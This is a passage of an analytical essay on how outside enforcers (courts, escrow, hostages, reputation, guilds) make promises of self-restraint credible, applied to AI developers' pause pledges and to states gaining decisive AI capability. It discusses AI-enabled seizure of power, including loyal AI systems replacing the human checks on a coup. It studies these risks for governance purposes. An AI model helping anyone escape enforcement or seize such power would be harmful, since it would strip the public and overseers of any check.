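# External enforcers that make promises of self-restraint credible

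## Why a promise of self-restraint needs someone to enforce it

A promise of self-restraint is a powerful party's promise not to use some of its power, or to share it or give it up. Monarchs have made such promises to parliaments and lenders, nuclear states have made them to each other, and AI companies now make them to the public. These promises are easy to doubt because a party strong enough for its restraint to matter is often strong enough to go back on its word. An outside enforcer is someone other than the promisor who can impose a loss on it for breaking the promise, which makes the promise more believable. The study of these enforcers draws on game theory, contract and charity law, and the history of relations between states. It has become more pressing because some AI developers and governments may come to hold more power than any court, regulator or rival could check.

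The AI company Anthropic (2023) made a promise of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted AI models into safety levels by how dangerous their capabilities were and set required safeguards for each level. If the company became able to build stronger models before it could meet the required safeguards, it would "pause the scaling" or delay the release of new models. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company called this pledge perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

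If the pledge comes due when the company has a model past the threshold, its safeguards aren't ready, and its competitors have not stopped, each week of pausing would lose it revenue and let competitors gain on it. The company would already have the benefits of having promised (goodwill, recruits, some patience from critics), and pausing would not earn them again.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pause commitment and turned many of its plans into public but nonbinding goals. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the highest safeguards alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."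 According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which rated several systems of AI governance, the company made the revision without consulting affected parties, safety researchers or government bodies.

The reasons may well be good. Williams and Freund largely accept them in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, and point out that earlier versions already let the company lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. But people had relied on the pledge. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, quotes the critic Oliver Habryka, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. The image comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens without steering toward them. His sailors, with wax in their ears, tie him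 to the mast and tighten the ropes when he begs them to let go. Anthropic had no equivalent of the sailors to hold it to its pledge.

### The commitment problem

The commitment problem is that others do not believe a promise when they can see that its maker will later gain by breaking it. The economist Thomas Schelling's classic account, *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), describes a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. Even a sincere promise of silence is worth little, because the prisoner will have no reason to keep it once he is free. Schelling's solution is for the prisoner to confess to something that exposes him to blackmail or, if he has nothing to confess, to commit such an act in front of the kidnapper. This gives the kidnapper the means to punish him if he talks.

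Even a sincere promisor needs its future incentives to change in a way the other side can see if its promise is to be credible.

A party can sometimes make its promise of self-restraint credible alone, by destroying the option it promises not to use. Schelling's examples include burning one's bridges and two countries wrecking an island so that neither can put a base on it. This works when the act is visible and nobody can reverse it. Few acts in AI are like that. A company that stops training can start again, and a company that wrote its own safety policy can rewrite it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, had reached version 3.4 by July of that year.

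A more ambitious version would build the restraint into the technology. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. One option they consider is to build AI systems that lack the relevant capabilities, or that refuse to use them even when the operator asks. They find serious obstacles. Developers cannot yet make refusals reliable. Anyone with a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its behavior) can cheaply remove the refusals. And a restrained system might still help to build an unrestrained successor.

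Someone who promises self-restraint can usually still break the promise, so its credibility has to depend on what other people would do to them if they did. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. Schelling explains this right as the power to make a promise, since a firm that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract.

Some promises are self-enforcing. They need no stronger party behind them because keeping them is in the maker's own interest. If two firms expect to trade for years, each may deal honestly because the future business is worth more than one act of cheating. Even then, each firm has this interest only because the other is free to stop trading with it.

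### The enforcement condition

Schelling writes in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) that enforcement requires at least an authority that can punish and an ability to tell when punishment is due. He adds that the penalty must be large enough. In one of his games, a player gains 2 by going back on a commitment, so a penalty smaller than 2 changes nothing, because the other player sees that the first player will take the gain and accept the penalty.

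These points fit into one line. The promisor keeps its promise if

B ≤ pL

where B is the gain from breaking it, p is the chance that someone detects the breach and punishes it, and L is the loss that the punishment imposes.

Suppose a company has promised to pause for six months and has put up $5 billion (L), which it forfeits if it is caught and punished for breaking the promise. Carrying on in secret would earn it $2 billion (B). If the chance of detection and punishment is 50 percent, the expected loss is $2.5 billion, so the company pauses. If the chance is 30 percent, the expected loss is only $1.5 billion, so it carries on. The tipping point is B/L, or 40 percent.

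B is the gain at the moment of temptation, which may be far larger than anyone guessed when the company made the promise. The number p combines several steps, since someone must notice the breach, prove it, and then be willing to act. L includes only losses that depend on the breach, so it excludes money that a promisor spends to show good faith and loses whatever it does later. Patell and Guest make this point about states that may gain overwhelming power. An aggressive government would gladly pay such a cost to look restrained, then strike later.

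The condition also leaves out conscience, because it includes only the promisor's expected gains and losses. Many people keep promises they could profit from breaking, but outsiders cannot observe their scruples, and the people who have them may leave. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem, in which a government's aims can change with its personnel or as dominance comes within reach.

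### The enforcers and what each can take

A bond is something of value that the promisor forfeits if it breaks its promise. The main kinds of enforcer differ in who holds the bond and in what they must see before they can act.

A court can award damages, or forbid an act and punish disobedience with fines or prison. It needs a claimant with standing (the legal right to bring the claim), terms definite enough to judge, evidence, and assets or people within its reach. Schelling mentions a contractor who has nothing to pay damages with, in a country that does not imprison debtors. Such a contractor may be unable to make a bargain.

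A US state's attorney general is its chief legal officer and usually supervises charities. If an AI developer's assets are in a charitable trust, the law dedicates them to a public purpose and forbids diverting them to private gain. The attorney general can sue to block a diversion or recover the assets, while ordinary members of the public mostly lack standing to sue. To do so, the office needs access to the organization's financial records and the details of its deals, and it must act while the assets are still within the state's jurisdiction.

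An escrow holder is a neutral third party that keeps an asset and releases it only on stated conditions. Schelling describes two people who distrust each other finding a third whom both trust, and letting him hold the stakes. Because the holder already has the asset, it doesn't need to seize anything. But it must know whether the promisor has met the conditions, and withstand pressure to hand the asset back early.

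A hostage is a bond held by the party that received the promise. Hostages used to be people but are now usually assets. The holder must keep physical or legal control of the hostage and judge how much the promisor would mind losing it. In Schelling's example, a king who sends his daughter to an enemy court may be unable to convince the enemy that he does not secretly dislike her.

Audiences, meaning customers, investors, employees, allies and voters, can also enforce a promise by withholding future business or cooperation. What the promisor stands to lose this way is called its reputational bond. Audiences have nothing to seize, but they must know what the promisor promised and what it did, and they must have an alternative to dealing with it. Williams and Freund think the old pause pledge did raise the reputational stakes for Anthropic, since releasing a model without adequate safeguards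 would have drawn heavy public scrutiny. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, counts reputational losses, along with political and monetary ones, as the losses that make a statement a "costly signal" rather than mere talk.

Enforcers have their own interests, which the promisor or its counterpart may exploit. Schelling imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer bets a third party $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000 for it. The bet commits him, because he would lose more by paying above $16,000 than he would gain from the house. But the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. An enforcer who would accept a small payment to release the promisor lowers p, as does one who cannot observe a breach.

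### What decisive AI capability does to the condition

Decisive AI capability is AI capability that would let its holder prevail over every rival and every authority that might resist it. This matters here because those authorities include the holder's own enforcers. The idea is close to "decisive strategic advantage," a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition of it as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination."

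Nobody knows whether such capability is possible. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear, because a state would have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to below a disastrous level, and several demanding technical conditions would have to hold. But a promise can fail well before a state reaches that point, because growing capability can shift all three terms in the wrong direction.

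The gain from breaking the promise rises first, from launching a product a few months early to gaining lasting power over competitors or other states. If B in the earlier example grows from $2 billion to $200 billion, the $5 billion bond no longer deters a breach, even if detection is certain.

Breaches also become harder to detect and prove. Anthropic has already been unable to say whether some of its models had crossed its own thresholds. Williams and Freund add that its old policy gave the company a reason to stay silent, because declaring a threshold crossed would trigger costly safeguards or a pause, and that the new policy still relies largely on self-reporting. Checking a state's promise would be harder still. Patell and Guest note that rivals would have to rule out hidden AI systems, which might mean tracking large amounts of computing hardware across the country. In *Commitment ability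 in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä argues that an arbitrator checking whether AI systems mean to honor their commitments to one another would have to remain far more competent than those systems as they grew. A court facing a promisor with decisive AI capability would instead be less capable than the party it was judging, and the promisor could presumably also use its AI to argue that it had not broken its promise.

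People inside the organization are a further check, because they are often the ones who leak news of a breach or refuse to carry it out. AI may remove this check. *AI-enabled coups* observes that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, but AI systems loyal to one person could replace them.

Last, the state loses less by breaking its promise. Patell and Guest point out that if AI brings enormous economic growth, sums that look large today may look trivial later. Reputation also becomes a weaker restraint, because states punish one another through repeated dealings, which a dominant state might no longer need. Patell and Guest think some loss would remain, since a country may prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling a resentful one, but they doubt that this would be enough by itself to make the state keep its promise. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*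 (2026) describes the end point as a move "from anarchy to hierarchy," where "anarchy" is the international relations term for a world with no authority above states.

Schelling had already described the military form of this problem. He compared the nuclear balance of terror to a total exchange of hostages, in which each side leaves its population exposed to the other. The comparison holds, he added, only while neither side can destroy the other's power to strike back, because a state that could do so would, in effect, have its hostages home again. He also wrote that a nation about to acquire an "absolutely potent surprise-attack weapon" might want to forswear it, "if there is any possible way to do so," to forestall a desperate last-minute attack by an enemy. The promisor has most reason to bind itself before it has the capability, which is also when enforcers can still reach it, but the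 binding has to hold afterward.

### Firms and states as promisors

The state can fine a firm, sue it, close it or jail its officers without the firm's permission. In mid-2026 the US government twice stepped in to restrict or delay access to the most advanced AI models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Some developers are in effect asking for more outside enforcement. In June 2026, less than four months after giving up its own pause pledge, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

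A leading state has nobody who can reliably hold it to a promise of self-restraint. Its own courts and legislature can restrain it only as long as the government obeys them, and rivals can retaliate only as long as they are able. Schelling writes that the only guaranteed punishment between states is what the injured party can do by itself when it denounces the agreement. A leading state also has a reason not to make the promise at all. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in September 2026 that "we can't pause" because China would not.

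A government may have the power to enforce a firm's promise to slow down and choose not to. If it wants its firms ahead of China's, it has little reason to punish one of them for breaking that promise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* found that AI developers' voluntary commitments had the highest capability asymmetry and the weakest institutional design in its sample. It also notes that a US executive order of January 2025 revoked earlier federal safety requirements.

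The line between companies and states can blur in other ways. Governments buy AI from companies and may draw closer to them, and foreign rivals may already see little difference between the two. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts interpreted the success of AlphaGo, a program the company DeepMind built to play the board game Go. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. And a firm that gained decisive AI capability for itself would still be subject to a state's laws, but the state could no longer enforce them against it.

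## Models of bonds, hostages, escrow and reputation

An enforcer that nobody can overpower can still fail. It may miss a breach, hold a bond too small to deter one, or keep a bond it should return. Economists and sociologists have modeled these failures mostly for ordinary business, where a supplier or an employer must decide whether to rely on someone. If the enforcer can always collect what the promisor forfeits, the remaining questions are how large the bond must be and who should hold it.

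### The trust game

The sociologist Werner Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, starts from the trust game, in which two players move in turn. One of them, the counterpart, decides whether to rely on the promisor. If it does not, both get 0. If it does, the promisor can keep its promise, and each gets 40, or break it, in which case the promisor gets 90 and the counterpart loses 60. (The numbers are only an illustration, and any others in the same order would do.)

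A promisor that cares only about its payoff will break the promise to get 90 instead of 40. The counterpart can predict this, so it never relies on the promise, and each gets 0 instead of 40.

Now let the promisor post a bond worth H before the counterpart decides. In Raub's simplest version, a promisor that breaks its promise loses the bond for certain, so keeping the promise pays if H is more than 50, the difference between 90 and 40. That difference is B, the gain from breaking the promise. Real enforcers miss some breaches, though. If a breach leads to forfeiture only with probability p, breaking the promise is worth 90 − pH on average, and the promisor keeps it if 40 ≥ 90 − pH. In general,

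H ≥ B/p

This is the enforcement condition with the bond replacing L. The bond must be at least 62.5 when p is 0.8 and at least 500 when p is 0.1, which is more than twelve times what the promisor earns by keeping its word.

In the simple model, a bigger bond can always make up for poor detection. Raub counts this as a weakness, since it implies that people would post bonds of any size, and they don't. One reason is that an honest promisor may lose its bond through bad luck or a mistaken verdict. Suppose this happens 5 percent of the time. A breach then raises the chance of losing the bond only from 0.05 to p, so the bond has to be larger to deter it. At p = 0.8 the bond has to rise to about 67, and an honest promisor expects to lose about 3 of its 40. At p = 0.1 the bond has to be 1,000, and an honest promisor expects to lose 50. It would do better not to make the promise, so no bond works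 in that case.

### Williamson's hostages

The economist Oliver Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, observed that credible commitments appear mainly alongside irreversible, specialized investments. Williamson (1985) explains why in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*. A supplier can fill an order with general-purpose equipment or with equipment built for one buyer, which is cheaper to run but worth nothing elsewhere. The buyer orders before it learns what the product is worth to it, and may cancel once it knows. If it cancels, the supplier loses its investment in the specialized equipment.

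Suppose the product will turn out to be worth anything from $0 to $100 to the buyer, with every value equally likely. A unit costs $60 to make with general-purpose equipment. The special equipment costs $15 up front and then $20 a unit. If the buyer can cancel freely, the supplier must charge $50 to break even, because at that price it will make a sale only half the time. The buyer then cancels whenever the product is worth less than $50, even though making it would cost only another $20.

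A hostage fixes this. The buyer agrees that if it cancels, it will give the supplier something that is worth $15 to both of them. The supplier then recovers its $15 whether or not the buyer cancels, so it can lower the price to $35. The buyer now takes delivery whenever the product is worth more than $20, because paying $35 is then better than losing the hostage.

| Arrangement | Price | Buyer takes delivery if the product is worth more than | Buyer's expected gain |
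|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose equipment | $60 | $60 | $8.00 |
| Special equipment, no hostage | $50 | $50 | $12.50 |
| Special equipment, $15 hostage that is worthless to the supplier | $40 | $25 | $13.13 |
| Special equipment, $15 hostage that the supplier values in full | $35 | $20 | $17.00 |

The supplier breaks even in every case, so the buyer gets the whole benefit of the hostage and has a reason to offer one without any pressure.

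The familiar advice to choose a hostage that is valuable to the giver and worth little to the holder applies only when the hostage serves to screen out bad risks, such as buyers who never meant to pay. The holder will not be tempted to keep such a hostage. In Williamson's example, a king who loves two daughters equally and has to give one as a hostage should send the ugly one. But a supplier that may lose money wants a hostage it can use. If the hostage is worthless to the supplier, the price rises to $40 and most of the buyer's benefit disappears.

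A hostage that the holder values also gives the holder a reason to bring about the breach. Williamson describes two ways to do this. The holder can keep to the letter of the contract while withholding information the other side needs, or do its own part so grudgingly that the deal falls through. Both are hard to detect and harder to prove. The holder may also have lied about its investment. In the example, a supplier that never bought the special equipment would lose $25 by making the product for $60 and selling it for $35, but would gain $15 if it provoked the buyer into canceling.

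An unsigned online summary of Williamson's 1983 article rejects the whole argument because, after a breach, the holder will do whatever suits it with the hostage, regardless of what it threatened before. This is a good objection when the hostage is troublesome to destroy. It has less force when the hostage is money, since a holder with a valid claim will be glad to keep it, but the drawback is that the holder also has a reason to keep the money when its claim is invalid.

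Where possible, Williamson prefers a remedy in which each side puts its own assets at risk. Two firms that each build special equipment to supply the other will both lose if the trade stops, and neither has handed over anything the other could steal. He suggests this may explain why rival oil companies supply one another under long-term agreements, a practice that competition authorities had treated as a sign of collusion.

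In his model, the $15 hostage equals the supplier's loss, so the buyer still cancels when it gains more from canceling than the supplier loses. That is sensible for canceled orders, but a promise of self-restraint needs a bond that prevents the breach. Such a bond has to be set by the promisor's gain, as in the trust game. If the promisor stands to gain more than everyone else stands to lose, a bond that only covers the damage will not stop the breach.

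### Binding, compensation and signaling

*Hostage Posting as a Mechanism of Trust* (Raub 2004) combines three functions of a hostage in a single model. Raub's later survey illustrates them with an employer that is considering paying for an employee's training but fears that he will take the training and leave. The employee can sign a contract to repay some of the cost if he quits early, or he can buy a house nearby, which he would have to give up to work for a distant competitor.

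Either hostage binds the employee to the job, because he would lose more by quitting. Raub finds that the hostage must be worth enough to the employee to offset what he would gain by leaving, and that its value to the employer doesn't matter for this purpose.

Only the repayment contract compensates the employer. Compensation becomes necessary when the employer faces a high risk of losing its investment even though the employee is honest, for instance because he falls ill. If that risk is small, a hostage that is worthless to the employer will do. (In laboratory experiments, Raub notes, compensation has had a strong effect on trust.)

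The house can also serve as a signal. The employer doesn't know whether the employee expects an offer from elsewhere. An employee who does expect one gives up more by moving, because the move weakens his bargaining position with the other employer, so his willingness to move is evidence that no offer is coming. In the model, a hostage can signal reliability only if the reliable type gives up less by posting it than the unreliable type does. A cash deposit that costs both types the same to post doesn't reveal which type posted it, although it may still bind them both.

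A bond is also less vulnerable than a signal to the "type shift" problem. A signal is evidence only about the leaders who sent it, but if those leaders posted a bond, their successors would lose the same amount by forfeiting it.

All three jobs also require that posting the hostage not cost too much. The costs Raub counts are lawyers' fees, the lost use of the asset, and the risk that the holder unexpectedly fails to return it. He acknowledges that treating this last risk as a fixed cost is a simplification. The holder chooses whether to return the hostage, so in a fuller model both sides could cheat.

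### Escrow

In escrow neither side holds the bond. The arrangement has four parts, and it can fail at any of them.

The promisor first deposits the asset, which might be money, shares or, in some proposals for AI, chips or cryptographic keys, with an agent. The deposit has to put the asset beyond the promisor's control, which a pledge to pay later does not do. The parties also write down the release condition: what counts as keeping the promise, until what date, and who gets the asset in each case. Someone then has to verify whether the promisor has met the condition. The agent may do this itself, but often it agrees only to act on a specified document, such as an inspector's certificate. The agent also has to be independent enough to follow the instructions when one side presses it not to.

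Escrow helps most with collection. Suppose an enforcer has a 50 percent chance of noticing a breach, an 80 percent chance of proving it once noticed, and a 25 percent chance of then finding assets to seize. Then p = 0.1, and if B is 50, the bond has to be 500. Putting the asset in escrow makes collection certain, so p rises to 0.4 and the bond can fall to 125. Escrow also avoids leaving the hostage with a counterpart that might refuse to return it.

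Escrow does not by itself help anyone notice or prove a breach. If the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on the default that the parties wrote into the release condition. If the escrow agent returns the bond unless someone proves a breach, the promisor gains by hiding evidence. If the promisor must prove that it complied to get the bond back, it has a reason to open its records, but an honest promisor is more likely to lose its bond because it could not prove that it never broke the promise.

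It also matters who receives the forfeited asset. If the counterpart receives it, the counterpart still gains from a contrived breach, although it now has to deceive the agent or the inspector. If a charity receives it, the counterpart loses this temptation but also gets no compensation for a real breach. In that case, if the two parties can release the bond by agreement, as escrow contracts often allow, a promisor caught in a breach can offer the counterpart 10 to sign the release. The counterpart would otherwise get nothing, so it may well accept, and the promisor loses 10 instead of 125. To prevent this, the parties have to give up their power to jointly release the bond, or give a veto to someone who would lose by the release.

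The enforcement condition also applies to the agent, which has made a promise of its own. A promisor about to lose a bond of 125 would pay the agent almost 125 to get it back. If forfeited bonds go to the counterpart, the counterpart would pay about as much for a false finding of breach. The agent stays honest only if it expects to lose more than the bribe by taking it. Poor detection therefore increases both the bond required and the bribe a party would pay. An agent that holds a thousand such deposits could also disappear with all of them. Professional agents are usually deterred by the law and by the business they would lose if their clients stopped trusting them.

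### Reputation as a bond

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, study promises that no court or other third party will enforce. Before buying a product, customers can check only that it meets some minimum quality, but they learn its true quality afterward and tell every other customer at no cost. A firm that cheats once loses all its future sales of anything better than the minimum. The firm will still always cheat if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, because it then earns nothing extra on the sales it would lose.

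To have something to lose, the firm must charge more than its costs. Take a firm that sells one unit a year, which costs 100 to make well and 50 to make badly, and let the interest rate be 5 percent. By cheating, the firm saves 50 once. By staying honest at a price P, it earns P − 100 every year, and those earnings from next year onward are worth (P − 100)/0.05 today. The firm stays honest if this is at least 50, which means a price of at least 102.50. In general,

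P ≥ c + r(c − c₀)

where c is the cost of the promised quality, c₀ the cost of the worst quality that customers cannot spot in advance, and r the interest rate. The economist Carl Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derives this formula.

The discounted value of the premium is the firm's reputational bond, which is 50 in this example. Shapiro also lets some bad quality go unobserved, which has the same effect as dividing the interest rate by the chance that customers notice. If they notice 80 percent of the time, the premium has to be about 3.13 and the bond is 62.5. At 10 percent, the premium has to be 25 and the bond is 500. These are the same bonds as in the trust game, but here customers fund them a little with each purchase by paying the premium, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money."

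In these models, competitors can't undercut a firm that charges more than its costs, because customers who understand firms' incentives take a lower price as a sign that the seller will cheat. New firms can still enter, but they first have to pay for a reputation. In Shapiro's version, a newcomer's product costs 100 to make but sells for 50 until customers learn that it is good. The newcomer loses 50 at the start and then earns 2.50 a year, an ordinary 5 percent return. In the published version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro 1983), the price premium therefore both deters cheating and repays the investment in reputation.

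In Klein and Leffler's version, firms compete by spending on things that would be worthless if customers left, such as an expensive sign or a celebrity endorsement. Customers can infer from this spending that the firm is counting on years of future sales. Only the part of the spending that the firm could not recover counts as a bond, so a headquarters that it could resell at full price adds nothing.

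By the same logic, a company's reputational bond is the future profit it would lose if people stopped believing its promise, which is much less than its revenue. An AI developer's customers may care a lot about price and performance but very little about whether it keeps a pledge to pause, and customers who would stay after a breach add nothing to the bond.

Klein and Leffler thought that a diversified firm could stake its whole business on the quality of each product if customers who felt cheated on one would stop buying the others. Rasmusen (2012), in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding*, extends their model and finds that a firm can use its reputation this way only if it has a monopoly on at least one of the products. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, shows that sellers who choose their quality once and for all choose a lower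 level than they would if customers could see it, because the reward for good quality comes with a lag.

If a court can enforce even a crude legal minimum, reputation becomes a better safeguard for the rest of the promise, because the firm has less to gain by cheating. If a regulator bans anything that costs less than 80 to make, the firm in the example can save at most 20 by cheating, and the necessary premium falls from 2.50 to 1.

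### Last periods and large prizes

A reputational bond consists entirely of future business, so it cannot deter cheating if everyone knows when that business will end. Suppose everyone knows a firm will close after ten years. In the tenth year it has no later sales to lose, so it will cheat at any price, and customers will pay only for minimum quality. The firm therefore has nothing to lose by cheating in the ninth year either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Klein and Leffler point out that no premium, however high, can prevent this.

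The argument holds only if the final date is known. If customers know only that the firm will close someday, a premium can still work, but it has to be larger. If the firm has a 10 percent chance each year of closing before the next, the premium in the example rises from 2.50 to about 8.30. If the chance is 50 percent, the premium is 55, which is more than the firm saves by cheating.

A posted bond does not unravel in this way, as long as the holder keeps it until the last date on which a breach could benefit the promisor. Williamson stresses that transactions in his hostage model can have a fixed end, unlike those in models that rely on repeat business.

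A single large prize can make reputation ineffective, just as a last period does. Raub calls this a "golden opportunity," when cheating is so profitable that the loss of future dealings does not deter it. The firm with a reputational bond of 50 will cheat if it gets one chance to gain 5,000 by doing so. To prevent this, customers would have had to pay a premium of 250 a year on a product that costs 100, starting before the chance arose.

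Sometimes no price premium is high enough to keep a firm honest. A higher price makes honesty more valuable, but it also increases what a cheating firm earns on every bad unit it sells. If the firm can expand its output far enough, the gain from cheating is larger. Klein and Leffler calculate that at an interest rate of 5 percent, a high enough premium will work as long as the cheating firm's extra output is less than 20 times what an honest firm would sell. They give money as an example of a product that fails this test, since it costs almost nothing to print, and say this is a reason governments usually supply it. A premium may likewise fail to keep an AI developer honest if it can run many more copies of a model at little extra cost.

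Reputation no longer works as a bond when the prize is so large that the winner doesn't need customers anymore. The promisor could still forfeit a posted bond, but that bond would have to grow with the prize. A contract can require the promisor to add to the bond as the possible gain grows, and to forfeit what it has already posted if it doesn't. But a promisor that can gain 5,000 will forfeit a bond of 62.5 rather than post another 6,000, so it has to make each addition before the possible gain exceeds the bond already posted.

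## Models of a promisor stronger than any enforcer

A king who posts a bond by leaving gold with a banker in his own capital can send soldiers to take it back, and no court can make him return it. He may still keep his promise because he will want something from other people later, and they may refuse if he breaks it. Economists and political scientists have built several models of rulers in this position. An AI developer or government that became stronger than its enforcers would be in the same position.

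### How much cooperation must be worth

Suppose other people's cooperation is worth S to the promisor in each period, compared with what it could get without them. If it breaks its promise, it gains B once and they never cooperate with it again. The promisor values a gain in the next period at δ times the same gain now, where δ lies between 0 and 1. Losing their cooperation therefore costs it δS + δ²S + δ³S and so on, which adds up to δS/(1 − δ). It keeps its promise if

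B ≤ δS/(1 − δ)

This is the enforcement condition when detection is certain and the only penalty is lost cooperation. Klein and Leffler's price premium is one example of S.

If B is 10 and S is 2, δ must be at least 0.83, so the promisor must care about the next period at least 83 percent as much as this one. The minimum rises to 0.95 if S is 0.5, and if S is zero, no promisor is patient enough.

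Because S is a difference, it can shrink even if other people are as useful as ever. A king who lives off customs duties loses a lot when foreign merchants leave, but he loses much less if his own subjects have learned to run the same trade.

The condition also assumes that the others actually stop cooperating, but often each of them would rather keep cooperating and leave the punishing to someone else.

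### How merchants could punish a ruler

Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast studied this difficulty in medieval trade in 1994. A ruler could promise foreign merchants safety, but once they had arrived with their goods he could rob them or let his subjects do so. The merchants could seldom retaliate by force because, as Greif (2006) explains in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, fortifications in this period were stronger than the weapons available to attack them. But the merchants could stay away, and the ruler would then lose their taxes.

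In the model, the total value of trade rises with the number of merchants up to an efficient level, where adding or removing one merchant barely changes the total. The city taxes the trade and pays to protect it, so the city can save money by leaving some merchants unprotected.

In an invented example, a city at the efficient level has 10,000 merchants, whose trade is worth 1,000,000 a year. It collects 150,000 in tax, spends 100,000 on protection and keeps 50,000. Losing a few merchants barely reduces its trade, which falls by a hundredth if it loses a tenth of them and by a ninth if it loses a third. The discount factor δ is 0.8, so a yearly loss starting next year counts as four times its amount. Leaving one merchant unprotected saves the city 10.

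| Who stays away afterward | City's yearly loss | City's total loss |
|---|---|---|
| The victim alone | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
| The victim and nine others who hear of it | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| All 10,000 merchants | 50,000 | 200,000 |

A boycott by the victim alone doesn't deter the city, because it loses almost nothing when one merchant leaves. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast prove that word of mouth also fails whenever the number of merchants who hear about an abuse is proportional to the number of victims. However large the proportion, the city can still profit by keeping the number of victims small enough.

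If a guild announces a boycott to everyone, the city has to consider the value of all its merchants rather than the last few. In the example, it would lose 200,000, and it could save only 100,000 even by cheating everyone at once. Even if the guild noticed the mistreatment of a single merchant only once in 10,000 times, the city would lose 20 on average to save 10.

The boycott is the weak point. Once most merchants have left, each one who comes back is worth a lot to the city, so the city has good reason to protect him and may even offer him a lower tax. Merchants who know this will ignore the guild. In the example, two-thirds of them can safely return, relying only on the threat that each would leave again if cheated, and they bring back eight-ninths of the trade. The boycott then costs the city about 22,000 in total, less than the 25,000 it could save by leaving a quarter of its merchants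 unprotected.

In this model, a guild may have to discipline its members as well as inform them. The Hanseatic League, an alliance of German trading towns, threatened to exclude boycott breakers permanently.

Rulers gained from strong guilds because more merchants came when they felt safe. Greif concludes more generally that a powerful party may benefit from helping weaker ones organize against it. By the same reasoning, an AI company that wanted people to believe its promises might help its employees or customers prepare a joint walkout.

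Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011) argue in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* that discipline may be unnecessary if the guild asks for compensation. They point out that medieval merchants typically boycotted a city only after it had refused to pay for their losses, and returned once it paid. Suppose the guild in the example demands 12.50 for each victim, payable the following year. At a δ of 0.8, this cancels the 10 that the city saved on each victim. Even a city that had cheated everyone would pay the 125,000, because recovering its trade is worth 250,000 to it.

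A merchant who breaks the boycott now has no assurance that the city will treat him fairly. The city can get all its merchants back by paying the guild, so it does better to cheat him too and then pay. Merchants foresee this and stay away without any threat from the guild.

The guild has to restrict its membership. If it defended every merchant who came, too many would come, and trade would exceed the efficient level. So it admits a limited number and ignores wrongs done to anyone else. A guild with this power would be tempted to act somewhat like a cartel and admit even fewer members, because each would then earn more. In the example, it would stop at two-thirds of the efficient number, since below that the city could deal safely with outsiders.

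Von der Fehr and Harbord also find that the case for a guild depends on how the city gains by cheating. If the city saves only the extra cost of protecting the last merchant's trade, which is tiny near the efficient level, individual boycotts work as well as collective ones. If it seizes merchants' goods, individual boycotts fail again. A promisor with overwhelming force could presumably seize goods.

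### Citizens and courtiers

A ruler's subjects usually can't leave, but they can resist. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the limits on a ruler as a coordination problem among citizens. Suppose a ruler can take 3 from either of two groups. A group that resists loses 1, and resistance succeeds only if both groups take part. The victims will resist if they expect the other group to join them, but the other group has had nothing taken and would lose 1 for no immediate benefit.

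A group the ruler has not targeted may still help the one he has, to avoid being next. If the groups stop protecting each other and each then has an even chance of losing 3 every year, a group that stands aside loses 1.5 a year on average. By the same repeated-game condition, applied to the enforcers, helping is worthwhile as long as δ is at least 0.4. The ruler can make helping less attractive by sharing what he takes from one group with the other.

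The groups also have to agree on what counts as a transgression. A constitution can settle this in advance, so that each citizen expects the others to react to the same act. A promise not to train a model above a stated size would give people a particular moment to act, if they could see the breach, while a promise to use AI "responsibly" would not.

Resistance must also have some chance of success. Grossman (2002) finds in *Constitution or Conflict?* that a constitution can be self-enforcing only if no party has a big advantage in civil conflict.

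Most rulers need people to do more than acquiesce. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) models a leader who recruits captains by promising them a share of the revenue after he wins. Once he has won, he doesn't need them until the next challenger appears, so he is tempted not to pay.

In Myerson's example, the leader's island yields 90 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, and every rival has 30 captains. To match a rival, the leader has to promise each of his own 30 captains 2.5 a year, or 75 in all. If he keeps this promise, he has 15 a year left and an even chance of surviving each challenge, which together are worth 100 to him at a discount rate of 5 percent.

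If each captain knows only how the leader treats him personally, the leader can quietly stop paying some of the others. Recruits expect this and worry that the force will be too small to win. Myerson calls such a leader absolute. Against an enemy with 30 captains, an absolute leader cannot credibly recruit anyone.

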